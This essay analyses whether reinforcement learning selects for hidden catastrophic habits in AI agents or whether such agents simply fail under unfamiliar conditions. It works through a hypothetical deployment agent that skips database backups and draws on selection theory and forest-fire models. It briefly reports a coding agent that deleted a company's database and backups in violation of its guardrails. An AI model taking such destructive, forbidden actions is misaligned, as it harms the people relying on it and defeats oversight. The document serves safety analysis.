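# Did training select for hidden catastrophic risk, or does the system simply break in unfamiliar situations?

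## Two explanations for the same rare disaster

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent attempts tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. An agent trained this way can work well for months and then cause a large loss. Such a loss has two main explanations, which call for different repairs.

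A hypothetical agent deploys software, installing new versions of a company's programs on the machines that customers use. Before each deployment, it can copy the company's database or skip the copy to save time. It scores well for months. Then a new version corrupts the data during installation, and the data can't be restored because the agent skipped the copy. Losses of this size do happen. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a software company's database and its backups together, for reasons unrelated to saving time.

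One explanation is that training rewarded the agent for skipping the backup, which saved a few minutes on every deployment. Corruption was so rare that it never occurred in training, so nothing offset that reward and the habit grew stronger. The other explanation is that the agent didn't recognize this deployment as dangerous, and the time saved played no part. It made backups before the kinds of deployments it had learned to treat as dangerous, but this one, perhaps a change to an unfamiliar kind of database, resembled none of them. The record of the accident shows that the agent made no backup, the installation went wrong and data was lost, which fits both explanations equally well.

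A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that an agent uses to choose its actions. Its *score* is the number used to rank its behavior in training or evaluation, calculated from a *finite sample* of episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. *Tail exposure* is the loss a policy risks from rare, very harmful events. It is hidden when it isn't reflected in the score, as when no deployment in the sample corrupts anything. The *premium* is the score a risky habit gains on ordinary episodes, when the disaster does not occur. For the deployment agent, it is the score gained from the minutes saved. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. *Ordinary brittleness* is failure in situations that training covered poorly, where the failing behavior had earned no premium.

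### Selecting for speed, and getting danger with it

The first explanation is a causal claim, so testing it means comparing the agent with one from a hypothetical second training run, with the same network and the same deployments, in which saving a minute earns no reward. If the second agent stands to lose less to corrupted data, the difference is *selected-for exposure*, the extra tail exposure that results from rewarding the risky habit in training. Selection may explain only part of an agent's exposure. A language model might already skip backups before RL begins, perhaps because many of the scripts it learned from do so, and then only the increase over that starting habit counts.

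The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew the distinction behind this definition in his book *The Nature of Selection* (1984). There is selection *for* a trait when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) restates the definition of selection *of* a trait: the individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it, whatever the reason. For example, a toy sorts round and square marbles with a filter that has round holes, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection *of* red marbles, but the toy selects *for* shape.

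Biology has cases with the same structure. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) discusses an example in which every animal with a heart that pumps blood also has a heart that makes a thumping noise, and vice versa. Only the pumping helped the animals survive. Biologists can establish this by intervening. They can muffle the noise without changing the pumping, or stop the pumping while keeping the noise, and observe the effect on survival and reproduction.

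Speed raised the deployment agent's score in training, and skipping the backup made it faster. Whether skipping was dangerous made no difference to the score. The rewards would have been the same if no program in the training sample could have corrupted data. So there was selection *for* speed and, with it, selection *of* danger. Nobody, including the agent, wanted the danger. The phrase "selected-for exposure" is therefore looser than Sober's usage. In his strict sense, training selected for the time-saving habit, and the exposure was a side effect, like the color of the marbles.

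Although RL usually trains one network rather than a population, selection can act on habits within that network. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection and learning algorithms with a single formal law, while acknowledging that machine learning more commonly adjusts one set of parameters than a population of alternatives. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe RL as strengthening or weakening "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that affect its actions, according to the behavior they cause. They define a pattern's influence counterfactually, as the degree to which it is responsible for what the agent does. A pattern that skips slow steps can gain influence through this process without the network representing risk.

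The simple counterfactual can mislead because, as Sober notes, claims of the form "without the cause, no effect" run into trouble when a second cause would produce the same effect. Suppose the reward also favors short command logs. If we remove only the reward for saved minutes, skipping still increases the total reward, so the second agent is as vulnerable as the first, and we wrongly conclude that the reward for saved minutes was not a cause. A fair comparison has to remove every way that skipping increases reward. Two runs can also differ merely because they started from different seeds (the random starting points of training), so the comparison should be between averages over many runs. Nobody has yet made such a comparison decisively for a catastrophic habit.

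### Rare is one thing, shifted is another

Either explanation can apply to a disaster that was rare in training or to one that lay outside the training distribution. Whether training gave a habit extra reward is a separate question from whether the disaster was unfamiliar.

A rare event can belong to the training distribution, in the sense that training might have drawn it at any time, and still be absent from the sample. Volume alone can then bring it out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the case of a model that responds safely throughout a small trial and reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured something similar in a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training it fell about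 once in 110,000 episodes, with starting poses that came from one fixed distribution throughout. There was no shift. Testers who drew poses at random needed, for the typical agent, about 110,000 episodes to see a single fall, and as a general rule confidence that a failure rate lies below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. Nor is there an obvious premium here, since the reward paid for standing. (Some stance might have paid on most poses and toppled on a few. The reward alone cannot exclude that.)

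Training can also reward behavior that fails only after conditions shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photographs, so a network had to use the ink to get the best possible score on these images. The ink is not there when the network is used to help with a diagnosis.

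Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, uses a very small model to show that whether training instills a shortcut and whether that shortcut causes failure in a new setting are separate questions. A classifier receives two signals, a stable one that is right equally often everywhere and a shortcut whose reliability varies by setting. In one of Li's simulations, the stable signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. Relying on the shortcut therefore improves training accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and with enough data the classifier adopts it. Li then keeps the training and the learned rule the same and changes only the setting in which the classifier is used. The classifier still does better than the stable signal would have done where the shortcut is right 85% of the time, but it does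 worse than a coin toss where the shortcut is right 35% of the time. Li also proves that when the stable signal is perfect, training still gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to decide an answer, so even a measurable pull toward a bad habit does not establish that an agent has adopted it.

Some cases are hard to assign to either explanation. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way. Running right had certainly earned reward in training, but heading for the coin would have earned just as much, so running right had no premium over that alternative. A premium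 is always a gain over some alternative, and for the deployment agent the relevant alternative is the same agent making the copy.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A failure is "structural" when the training score rewards the reliance that causes it, as with the ink. It is "underspecified" when many different solutions score equally well and an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, determines which one training returns. Structural failures should recur in every run, while underspecified ones should vary, so recurrence across runs is a rough test for a premium. The test can mislead, because failures can recur for other reasons. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun misbehaved consistently across seeds, apparently because "go right" is easier to learn than "go to the coin". Brittleness can also be uniform, since every run may fail on a kind of dangerous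 deployment that training never included.

### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

Suppose the company responds to the lost data by training the agent for longer on the same kind of deployments. This will probably help a little if the cause was ordinary brittleness, since Uesato and colleagues observe that agents from earlier in training typically fail more often than the final agent, and in related ways. But if training had been rewarding the agent for skipping a precaution, each further episode without a disaster rewards skipping it again, and more training makes the problem worse.

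*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves an extreme version of the second possibility: under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes a flawed objective over outcomes ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. The danger comes from the agent's competence, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields useful results. Because the agent already knows its environment, the theorem covers errors in what the objective values, but not disasters that a finite sample happened to miss.

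*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the backup example. A language model decides whether to refill a simulated patient's prescription. It can first ask questions about the patient's condition, but each one reduces its reward by 0.03, so skipping a question is rewarded in the same way as skipping a backup. After training on worked examples, the model asked 2.8 questions per case. RL on the outcome then cut this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431. But on high-risk patients, the score fell from 0.195 to 0.032, below the 0.151 the model scored before either kind of training.

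A premium would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show that training selected for the exposure. The held-out set had only seven high-risk patients, and the result comes from one seed. Murphy and Saenz also penalized questions in every run, so there is no comparison in which skipping questions did not improve the score. High-risk patients were in the training distribution, so the score could include their losses, but the penalties avoided on everyone else outweighed them.

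If training rewarded the hidden risk, the direct remedy is to change the score. In another task, on anticoagulant dosing, Murphy and Saenz offset the penalty for asking questions by giving extra credit for informative ones. The average number of questions rose from 1.4 with no credit to 2.7 with moderate credit and 4.1 with large credit, against an optimum of about 2.8, so the habit of asking too few questions did depend on the reward. But scores for patients at high risk of clots did not improve with the added questions (0.556 with moderate credit, 0.627 with none), because the hasty policy treated aggressively, which happened to suit those patients. Changing the score can therefore remove a habit without removing much of the danger, which has to be measured separately.

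Brittleness calls for wider training data. The same paper also has an example of brittleness, in a task about acute chest and abdominal pain. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the high-risk patients from the worked examples, the resulting model never chose emergency treatment. Training on worked examples is imitation and doesn't reward asking fewer questions, so the failure came from the missing examples rather than from such a reward. RL could not be expected to fix it either, because RL strengthens actions that the model at least sometimes tries.

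The two remedies overlap, because more varied training data can also change how much reward a habit brings. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior when the coin moved. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering coins over only the last fifth of each training level, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Once some coins lie elsewhere, running right no longer collects all of them, so the same scoring rule begins to favor the intended behavior. Corrupted deployments could do the same for the deployment agent, if training included enough of them for the losses to outweigh the minutes saved. But changing how much each minute counts in the score would not teach an agent to recognize a dangerous deployment that it had never learned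 to tell from a safe one.

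## When a score from a finite sample favors an unseen danger

Suppose that skipping the backup saves the deployment agent time worth 2 points per deployment. Without a backup, one deployment in 10,000 ends in disaster and loses 50,000 points, an average of 5 points per deployment. Skipping therefore produces an average net loss of 3 points per deployment, and training on an unlimited number of deployments would teach the agent to make the backup. Real training uses a finite sample, and in most samples of moderate size, skipping the backup scores higher than making it.

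### How often the disaster stays out of the sample

Let p be the probability that a deployment without a backup ends in disaster. If deployments are independent, the chance of no disasters in n deployments is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1/10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 deployments, 37% for 10,000 and 0.005% for 100,000. So in about nine out of ten samples of 1,000, skipping the backup appears to gain 2 points per deployment. A sample with one disaster is wrong in the other direction, since skipping then appears to lose 48 points per deployment. No sample of 1,000 can give the true average of −3 points, although the average over many samples approaches it.

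Only deployments in which the agent skips the backup count toward n. An agent that skips one backup in ten needs about 10,000 deployments to run the risk 1,000 times.

A sample can favor skipping backups even if it contains a disaster. Over 30,000 skipped backups, the agent saves time worth 60,000 points, which is more than it loses in one disaster. About 5% of samples that size contain no disaster and another 15% contain exactly one, so skipping scores better than backing up in about a fifth of them. At 100,000 skipped backups, where a sample contains ten disasters on average, skipping scores better about 1% of the time.

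Uesato and colleagues did a similar calculation for their simulated humanoid. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have over a 95% chance of catching a single fall, and the agent's entire training took fewer episodes than that. They also tried to rank 50 versions of the agent saved at even intervals during training, called *checkpoints*. When random testing ended, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so it could not rank those 36 against each other. A method that concentrated on difficult starting poses picked out an agent more than three times as robust.

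These tests measured only falls. If the score had also counted some everyday advantage, such as using less energy, that advantage would have decided the ranking of the 36, regardless of its effect on the risk of falling.

### Choosing among many candidates

Developers often choose among many versions of an agent, such as checkpoints or runs from different seeds. Suppose a company scores 1,000 candidates on 100 deployments each and keeps the best ten. The candidates differ in exposure, meaning how often they skip the backup, with a standard deviation of one skipped backup per hundred deployments. A candidate one standard deviation above average in exposure scores 2 points higher as a result. Skill also affects scores, with a standard deviation of 5 points, as does luck, with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some candidates draw slower machines. Exposure, skill and luck are independent,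 and no disaster occurs during scoring.

That last condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. If each candidate skips about five backups, the pool of 1,000 skips about 5,000, and the chance that no candidate has a disaster is about 61%. If one does, it can no longer be selected, but the other 999 keep their scores.

Plant and animal breeders have a formula for how far a trait moves when they keep only the highest-scoring individuals. Applied to the agents, it is:

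shift in mean exposure = selection intensity × covariance of exposure and score ÷ standard deviation of score

The selection intensity is the difference between the average score of the kept candidates and the average score of all candidates, in standard deviations. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2020) calculates it as the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction kept, which gives 2.67 for the top 1%. This assumes that scores are normally distributed. Breeders can count only the heritable part of a trait, but the company keeps the candidates themselves, so all of their exposure carries over.

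Each standard deviation of exposure adds 2 points, so the covariance is 2. The variance of the score is 2² + 5² + 3² = 38, so its standard deviation is about 6.16. The shift is 2.67 × 2 ÷ 6.16, or about 0.87 standard deviations. On average, the ten kept candidates skip about 0.87 more backups per hundred deployments than the pool they came from. With no premium, the covariance and the expected shift are both zero, however strict the selection.

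*Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses a close relative of this formula to predict how selecting apples on an instrument's readings would change what tasters perceive. Breeders call this a correlated response, and the agents' extra exposure is one as well. The apple study gives intensities of 1.76 for keeping the top 10% and 2.06 for the top 5%. With those figures, and the same skill and luck as before, the shifts in exposure (in standard deviations) are:

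| Premium (points per standard deviation of exposure) | Top 10% kept | Top 5% kept | Top 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.51 |

More careful scoring can make the shift larger. If the company tested each candidate on enough ordinary deployments to average out the luck, and still no disaster occurred, the standard deviation of the score would fall to 5.39 and the shift would rise from 0.87 to 0.99. The score would then track both skill and the premium more closely. If the company instead subtracted the average loss of 5 points for every skipped backup, each standard deviation of exposure would lower the score by 3 points, and keeping the top 1% would reduce exposure by about 1.22 standard deviations.

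### The Price equation

The breeders' formula is a special case of an equation that George Price derived for evolutionary biology. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, E is an average over the parents and w is relative fitness, the factor by which each parent's share of the population grows. The covariance, which *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* calls the "selection differential", is the part of the change that comes from selection. The other term covers changes between parent and offspring.

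For the company's candidates, z is exposure. Each kept candidate has a fitness of 100, because its share of the pool grows a hundredfold, and each discarded one has a fitness of zero. The covariance is therefore the average exposure of the ten kept candidates minus the average exposure of all 1,000. The transmission term is zero if the company deploys the ten unchanged. If it trains them further, any resulting change in exposure goes into that term.

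Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It would hold even if the company chose ten candidates at random, and their average exposure would typically differ from the pool's by about 0.3 standard deviations by chance. To remove chance, Gardner defines fitness as an expectation over the possible outcomes, which in practice means repeating the selection many times. A company that keeps a single agent and finds it 0.87 standard deviations more exposed than average has learned very little about the premium, because one agent drawn at random often differs from the average by that much.

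*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* shows how the selection term applies when there is no pool of candidates, as in most RL. This term is the slope of fitness with respect to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. As the variation among candidates shrinks toward a single set of parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises performance fastest. For the deployment agent, the gradient from disaster-free deployments points toward skipping, because skipping gains 2 points on each one. The law separates out parameter changes that do not come from performance, such as momentum carried over from earlier updates. Such a change could make an agent more exposed to disaster even if the premium contributed nothing.

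### The objection that gradient estimates are unbiased

Someone who trains agents might object that skipping loses 3 points on average, so training should on average make it less likely. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of RL for language models, estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. In their basic form, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient when averaged over many samples, and the true gradient includes the full penalty for disasters.

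That is correct about the average. Take 100 training runs with 1,000 skipped backups in each. About 90 of the runs meet no disaster, and in those skipping gains 2 points each time. The remaining runs contain about ten disasters between them. Altogether the agents save 200,000 points' worth of time and lose 500,000 points over 100,000 skipped backups, which is −3 points each, as the objection requires. But the company deploys an agent from one run, and nine times out of ten that run rewarded skipping throughout. The same holds whenever n times p is well below 1. (An early disaster can also put a learner off a risky option for good, so some learners drift toward caution instead.)

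In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) prove that an unbiased estimate can become very unreliable when the events that matter are rare. They compare the usual gradient estimate, which averages over all the data, with one that uses only the gradients from critical events such as near-collisions. Both are correct on average, but if critical events make up one part in 10,000 of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10,000 times that of the other. Liu and Feng add that the problem worsens as a vehicle improves, since a safer vehicle encounters fewer of the events it needs to learn from.

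The theorem assumes that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average. When that holds, the rest of the data don't push a learner that misses the critical events in any consistent direction, and it is brittle because it lacks information. The assumption is false for the deployment agent. Ordinary deployments push it steadily toward skipping, so training selects for a bad habit as well as failing to teach the agent about disasters.

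Gradient methods can struggle to learn from rare events even when those events appear in the sample. *Policy search with rare significant events* compares two versions of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with CMA-ES, which repeatedly generates candidate policies and moves toward the better ones. The task was to choose partners for cooperation. When only one event in ten mattered, the two PPO versions scored 35.7 and 24.9 on average, while CMA-ES scored 46.2, about as well as it did when every event mattered. The rare events were opportunities for reward, so the experiment is evidence about how hard it is to learn from rare events, but it does not show how a premium would act.

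One response is to change the sample. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm that adjusts how often the simulator presents each condition to improve the policy as much as possible at each step. The resulting policies were robust to significant rare events that random sampling would probably have missed. This method needs a simulator that can produce the dangerous condition on request, so someone must have thought to include it.

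### Disasters that count for less than they cost

The objection also assumes that a disaster counts in full when it occurs, but developers often limit the size of rewards to keep training stable. If the company caps any loss at 100 points, the disaster lowers the average score by 0.01 points per deployment, while skipping raises it by 2. Training would reward skipping even with an unlimited sample. Skipping would lower the average score only if the cap were above about 20,000 points.

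Pass/fail rewards make a disaster count for even less, because they score every failure the same. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for completing a deployment before a time limit and nothing otherwise. If skipping the backup lets it finish one more deployment on time in every 5,000, it gains twice as many points as it loses from a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 deployments.

Training algorithms can have a similar effect even when the reward has no cap. PPO uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when an action turned out worse than expected, PPO gains nothing more from that sample once this ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is often between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε is 0.2 and an agent skipped 90% of the time, a disaster stops lowering its probability of skipping once that probability reaches 72%. A single large step can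 overshoot this limit, but after that round of updates the ordinary deployments resume rewarding skipping. A rare disaster produces a large gradient, and according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), this kind of clipping shrinks large gradients and so makes gradient estimates less variable.

Some methods also rescale rewards within a small group of attempts so that their standard deviation is one. If one attempt in a group of eight ends in disaster and the other seven score the same, the disastrous attempt's rescaled reward is about −2.5, whether its original reward was 50 points below the others or 50,000.

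It is hard to say how much clipping matters in current agent training. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that gives agents extra reward for intermediate progress. Before clipping, these extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the attempt ends. Clipping breaks that property, and the paper does not claim that the clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The practical difference looked small. Clipping affected 0.4% to 5.2% of turns, and the reward in use correlated closely (0.91 to 0.99) with an unclipped variant. These figures are decent evidence about typical turns but offer little reassurance about a loss that occurs once in 10,000 deployments, because two rewards could agree on all the other deployments and differ by 49,900 points on that one.

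### Lucky winners and dangerous winners

A company that keeps its highest-scoring agents should expect them to do worse than their scores suggest, even if none of them has a dangerous habit. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one with a lucky error.

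The 1,000 candidates show how the optimizer's curse differs from selected-for exposure. The ten that the company keeps score about 16.5 points above the pool average, with 10.8 points from skill, 3.9 from luck and 1.7 from the premium. If the company tests them again on fresh deployments, they lose the 3.9 points from luck, which is the optimizer's curse. They keep the 1.7 points, because skipping backups saves time on the new deployments too, and they keep the additional exposure. Without any premium, the kept candidates would still lose about 4.1 points on the second test, but they would have no additional exposure. Whether a score drops or holds up on retesting therefore doesn't show whether a candidate carries a hidden danger.

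Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means pulling every score toward the pool's average. This corrects the company's expectations but doesn't change the ranking. Every score is equally noisy, so each moves the same proportion of the way to the average, and the same ten candidates win.

The company may even be right to choose these agents, because selection can make agents better on average while also making them more dangerous. Their additional exposure adds 1.7 points per hundred deployments but subtracts about 4.3 in expected disasters, while their skill adds 10.8.

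Luck also matters in another way when the company cares about its worst outcomes. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) separates the luck of the sample from the luck of the outcome. Its example is a retailer that orders too little stock because its data come from an unusually slow year, and then runs out in a week of normal demand. For the deployment agent, the luck of the sample is whether training happened to include a corrupted deployment, and the luck of the outcome is whether the next deployment corrupts the data.

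Besbes and Rieger measure tail risk by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. In their small example, choosing from a sample adds risk even though every decision is optimal. A safe action always gives a loss of 1, while a gamble gives a loss of 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes also averages 1, so the two actions are equally good by that measure. Suppose the choice depends on one past observation of the gamble, with the safe action chosen if the loss was 2 and the gamble chosen if it was 0. Over repeated draws of the past observation and the future outcome, the losses 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16, and the worst half averages 5/4. The additional 1/4 arises because different samples lead to different actions.

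Besbes and Rieger call this addition a "sample-risk premium". It is unrelated to the score premium of a risky habit, and it can be positive when no habit has a score premium. It also differs from the optimizer's curse, which concerns the gap between an estimate and the truth, whereas Besbes and Rieger compare two true measures of risk. The addition is zero if the company cares only about average losses. If the company cares about tail losses, the addition can be most of the excess risk compared with a decision-maker who knows the true distribution. It made up roughly 74% to 97% of that excess in their numerical examples, which use a standard method that treats the sample as the whole distribution.

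The average risk of the policies that training returns remains after this addition, and it is the useful part for asking what training selected. A premium raises that average, and brittleness can too. Repeated tests of one finished agent cannot separate the two kinds of luck, because its training sample stays fixed. To separate them, the company would have to train several agents on fresh samples and measure the exposure of each.

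### What each explanation predicts

If training selected for the exposure, the exposure should grow with the premium. In the table above, raising the premium from 1 to 4 points more than triples the shift in exposure when the company keeps the top 1%. The growth slows once the premium dominates the score, because the score then already tracks exposure almost as closely as it can. If the premium is small compared with differences in skill and luck, the shift may be too small to detect in a few runs.

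Exposure should also grow with the amount of optimization, as long as the premium is positive and disasters stay out of the score. Choosing more strictly from a fixed pool has a limited effect. Keeping one candidate in a thousand instead of one in a hundred raises the shift from 0.87 to about 1.09. RL can go further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so thousands of small changes toward skipping backups can lead to an agent that never makes one.

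The exposure should fall when training samples disasters and penalizes them heavily enough. Both conditions are necessary. A thousand corrupted deployments will not discourage skipping if the cap on losses keeps the penalty for each one below the value of the time saved by taking the risk, and a penalty of 50,000 points has no effect in a run where no disaster occurs.

Penalizing rare losses is itself difficult. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) trains policies for hedging, which means holding investments that offset the risk of others, and tries to reduce the average of their most extreme losses. At the strictest setting, which covers the worst 0.1% of cases, only a small fraction of the simulated losses directly determines the training objective. The paper compares this direct approach with extreme value theory, which estimates the frequency of extreme losses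 from the pattern of merely large ones. In simulations with unusually heavy losses, policies trained with extreme value theory made smaller errors at all four sample sizes. But the method needs large losses to extrapolate from. Skipping a backup does no harm in almost every deployment and great harm in a very few, so the ordinary record may contain no pattern to extend.

Ordinary brittleness does not depend on the premium. An agent that cannot recognize a dangerous change to an unfamiliar kind of database should fail equally often whether the minutes it saves earn 4 points or nothing, provided that it trained on the same deployments and learned equally well from them. An agent that earns points for speed may learn less, however, because it may inspect fewer databases during training. Its failures would look like ignorance, but they count as selected-for exposure because they would decrease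 if speed earned nothing.

The amount of training distinguishes the two explanations less clearly. Longer training made the humanoid agents more reliable, but long training on a narrow set of tasks can also make an agent worse at everything else. A rise in exposure to the hidden risk during training is therefore weak evidence that training selected for it. The evidence is much stronger if exposure doesn't rise in otherwise similar runs where the risky habit earns no extra reward.

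More data would not distinguish the two explanations, because both start from a disaster that the sample left out. Suppose the company trains a new agent with 100,000 skipped backups instead of 1,000, and the new agent has fewer accidents. The larger sample contains about ten disasters, which would have offset the reward for saving time if a premium was the cause, or shown the agent what a dangerous deployment looks like if brittleness was. If accidents do not decrease, the company still cannot tell whether a cap on losses left skipping profitable or ten examples were too few to learn from. The company can tell the explanations apart only by changing the premium while keeping the deployments the same.

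## Three cases in which the source of rare large losses could be traced

In studies of simulated forests and of neural networks that manage financial risk, researchers changed only what the score rewarded. Nobody can rerun a hedge fund's history with a different reward, but many funds must disclose what they own, so outsiders can look for danger in a fund's investments as well as in its results.

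### Forests planted for the highest yield

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, imagine a forester who plants trees on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or stays empty. One spark then lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing happens. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighboring trees. The average yield is

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

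where ρ is the share of cells with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

For comparison, Carlson and Doyle consider forests planted at random. At low densities, the trees form small, separate clusters, and fires stay small. Above a critical density, one giant cluster spans the grid. If it covers a fraction P of a very large grid, the spark hits it with probability P and burns a fraction P, for an average loss of P². If the cluster covers half the grid, for example, the average loss is a quarter of the grid. The yield of random forests peaks near the critical density and falls at higher densities.

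A designed forest does much better. Carlson and Doyle start with an empty 32 × 32 grid and add one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest average yield, given the known chance of a spark in each cell. The yields exceed 0.9. Lines of empty cells act as firebreaks and divide the trees into compact patches, which are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare. The sizes differ because firebreaks take up land that could grow trees, which is worthwhile only where fires are likely.

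The sizes of the fires in this forest follow a power law, which means that each time the size grows by a given factor, the frequency falls by a fixed factor. Very large fires are therefore much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Carlson and Doyle chose spark probabilities that fall off as quickly as the tail of a bell curve, so the sparks don't explain why large fires are so common.

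A power law is not evidence of optimization, however, because random forests near the critical density also produce one. Their fires are larger on average, even though they contain fewer trees. Optimization made the forest safer than random planting would, but it also moved the danger to places where sparks seldom land, which becomes clear when the sparks move. Moving them doesn't change the typical mix of fire sizes in a random forest, but in a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve, scattering them evenly makes large fires more common than small ones, with a frequency proportional to their size.

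Those fires follow a distribution shift, but they differ from ordinary brittleness because leaving the large patches undivided had raised the yield. The forest is also very sensitive to planting mistakes, since one stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch. The forester could guard against this too, but doing so would lower the yield somewhat.

### Making large fires count for more

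Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model mathematically, replacing the grid with continuous land of total area 1. Let p(r) be the probability density of a spark at location r, and s(r) the area of the patch around it. In two dimensions the average yield is

Y = 1 − ∫ p(r) s(r) dr − 2ag ∫ s(r)^(−1/2) dr

The first integral is the average area that burns. The second is the area that firebreaks take up, where a is the land used per unit length of firebreak and g is a constant that depends on the shape of the patches. Small patches have more boundary for their area, so this term grows as s shrinks. The yield is highest when

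s(r) = (ag / p(r))^(2/3)

If sparks are a thousand times rarer in one region than in another, the best patches in the region with fewer sparks are a hundred times larger. The expected loss per unit of land is still a tenth as high there, so a forester who cares about the average loss accepts the larger patches.

The power law follows from this formula. If sparks follow a bell curve, the chance that one lands where the density is below some value p is proportional to p. A fire of size s or more needs a spark where the density is at most ag × s^(−3/2), so its probability is proportional to s^(−3/2). Fires at least a hundred times as large are a thousand times rarer. Simulations on a 128 × 128 grid agreed well with this exponent. Real forest fires have an exponent of about −1/2, so very large fires are even more common in reality than in the model. Carlson and Doyle say their model is "at best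 remotely connected with forest management".

Newman and colleagues argue that maximizing an average can be ruinous even for someone with perfect knowledge, and they compare it to a known result about gambling. Suppose a gambler bets everything, every round, on a coin flip that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. This maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20% per round, but the chance that the gambler has any money left after 20 rounds is about 1 in 27,000.

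They therefore changed the objective. A fire that burns a share s of the forest leaves 1 − s. Instead of averaging 1 − s, they averaged

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

When α is 1, this is the same as minimizing the average loss. Lower values of α give large losses more than proportional weight. At α = −3, losing 90% of the forest is about 143 times as bad as losing half of it, compared with 1.8 times as bad at α = 1.

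For negative α, the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. In the grid simulation, average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 at α = −3 and to 0.888 at α = −5, a loss of less than 2%. Newman and colleagues caution that the loss could be larger in other models. They also conjecture, without testing it, that smaller patches would make the forest more robust to gaps in the firebreaks and to changes in where the sparks land.

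The larger fires under yield maximization occur because average yield gives a very large fire no more weight than many small ones that burn the same total area. They can't be a result of ignorance, since the sparks were the same in both versions and the forester knew their probabilities exactly.

The comparison that defines selected-for exposure removes the reward for the risky habit, which is not quite the same as increasing the penalty for large fires. Here the habit is leaving out firebreaks, and the reward is more land for trees. The formula covers this comparison too. If firebreaks took up an eighth as much land per unit of length, every patch would shrink to a quarter of its area. If they took up no land, the forester could divide the forest without limit, and large fires would disappear. The exponent of the power law would stay the same as the patches shrank, so it does not indicate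 the size of the premium.

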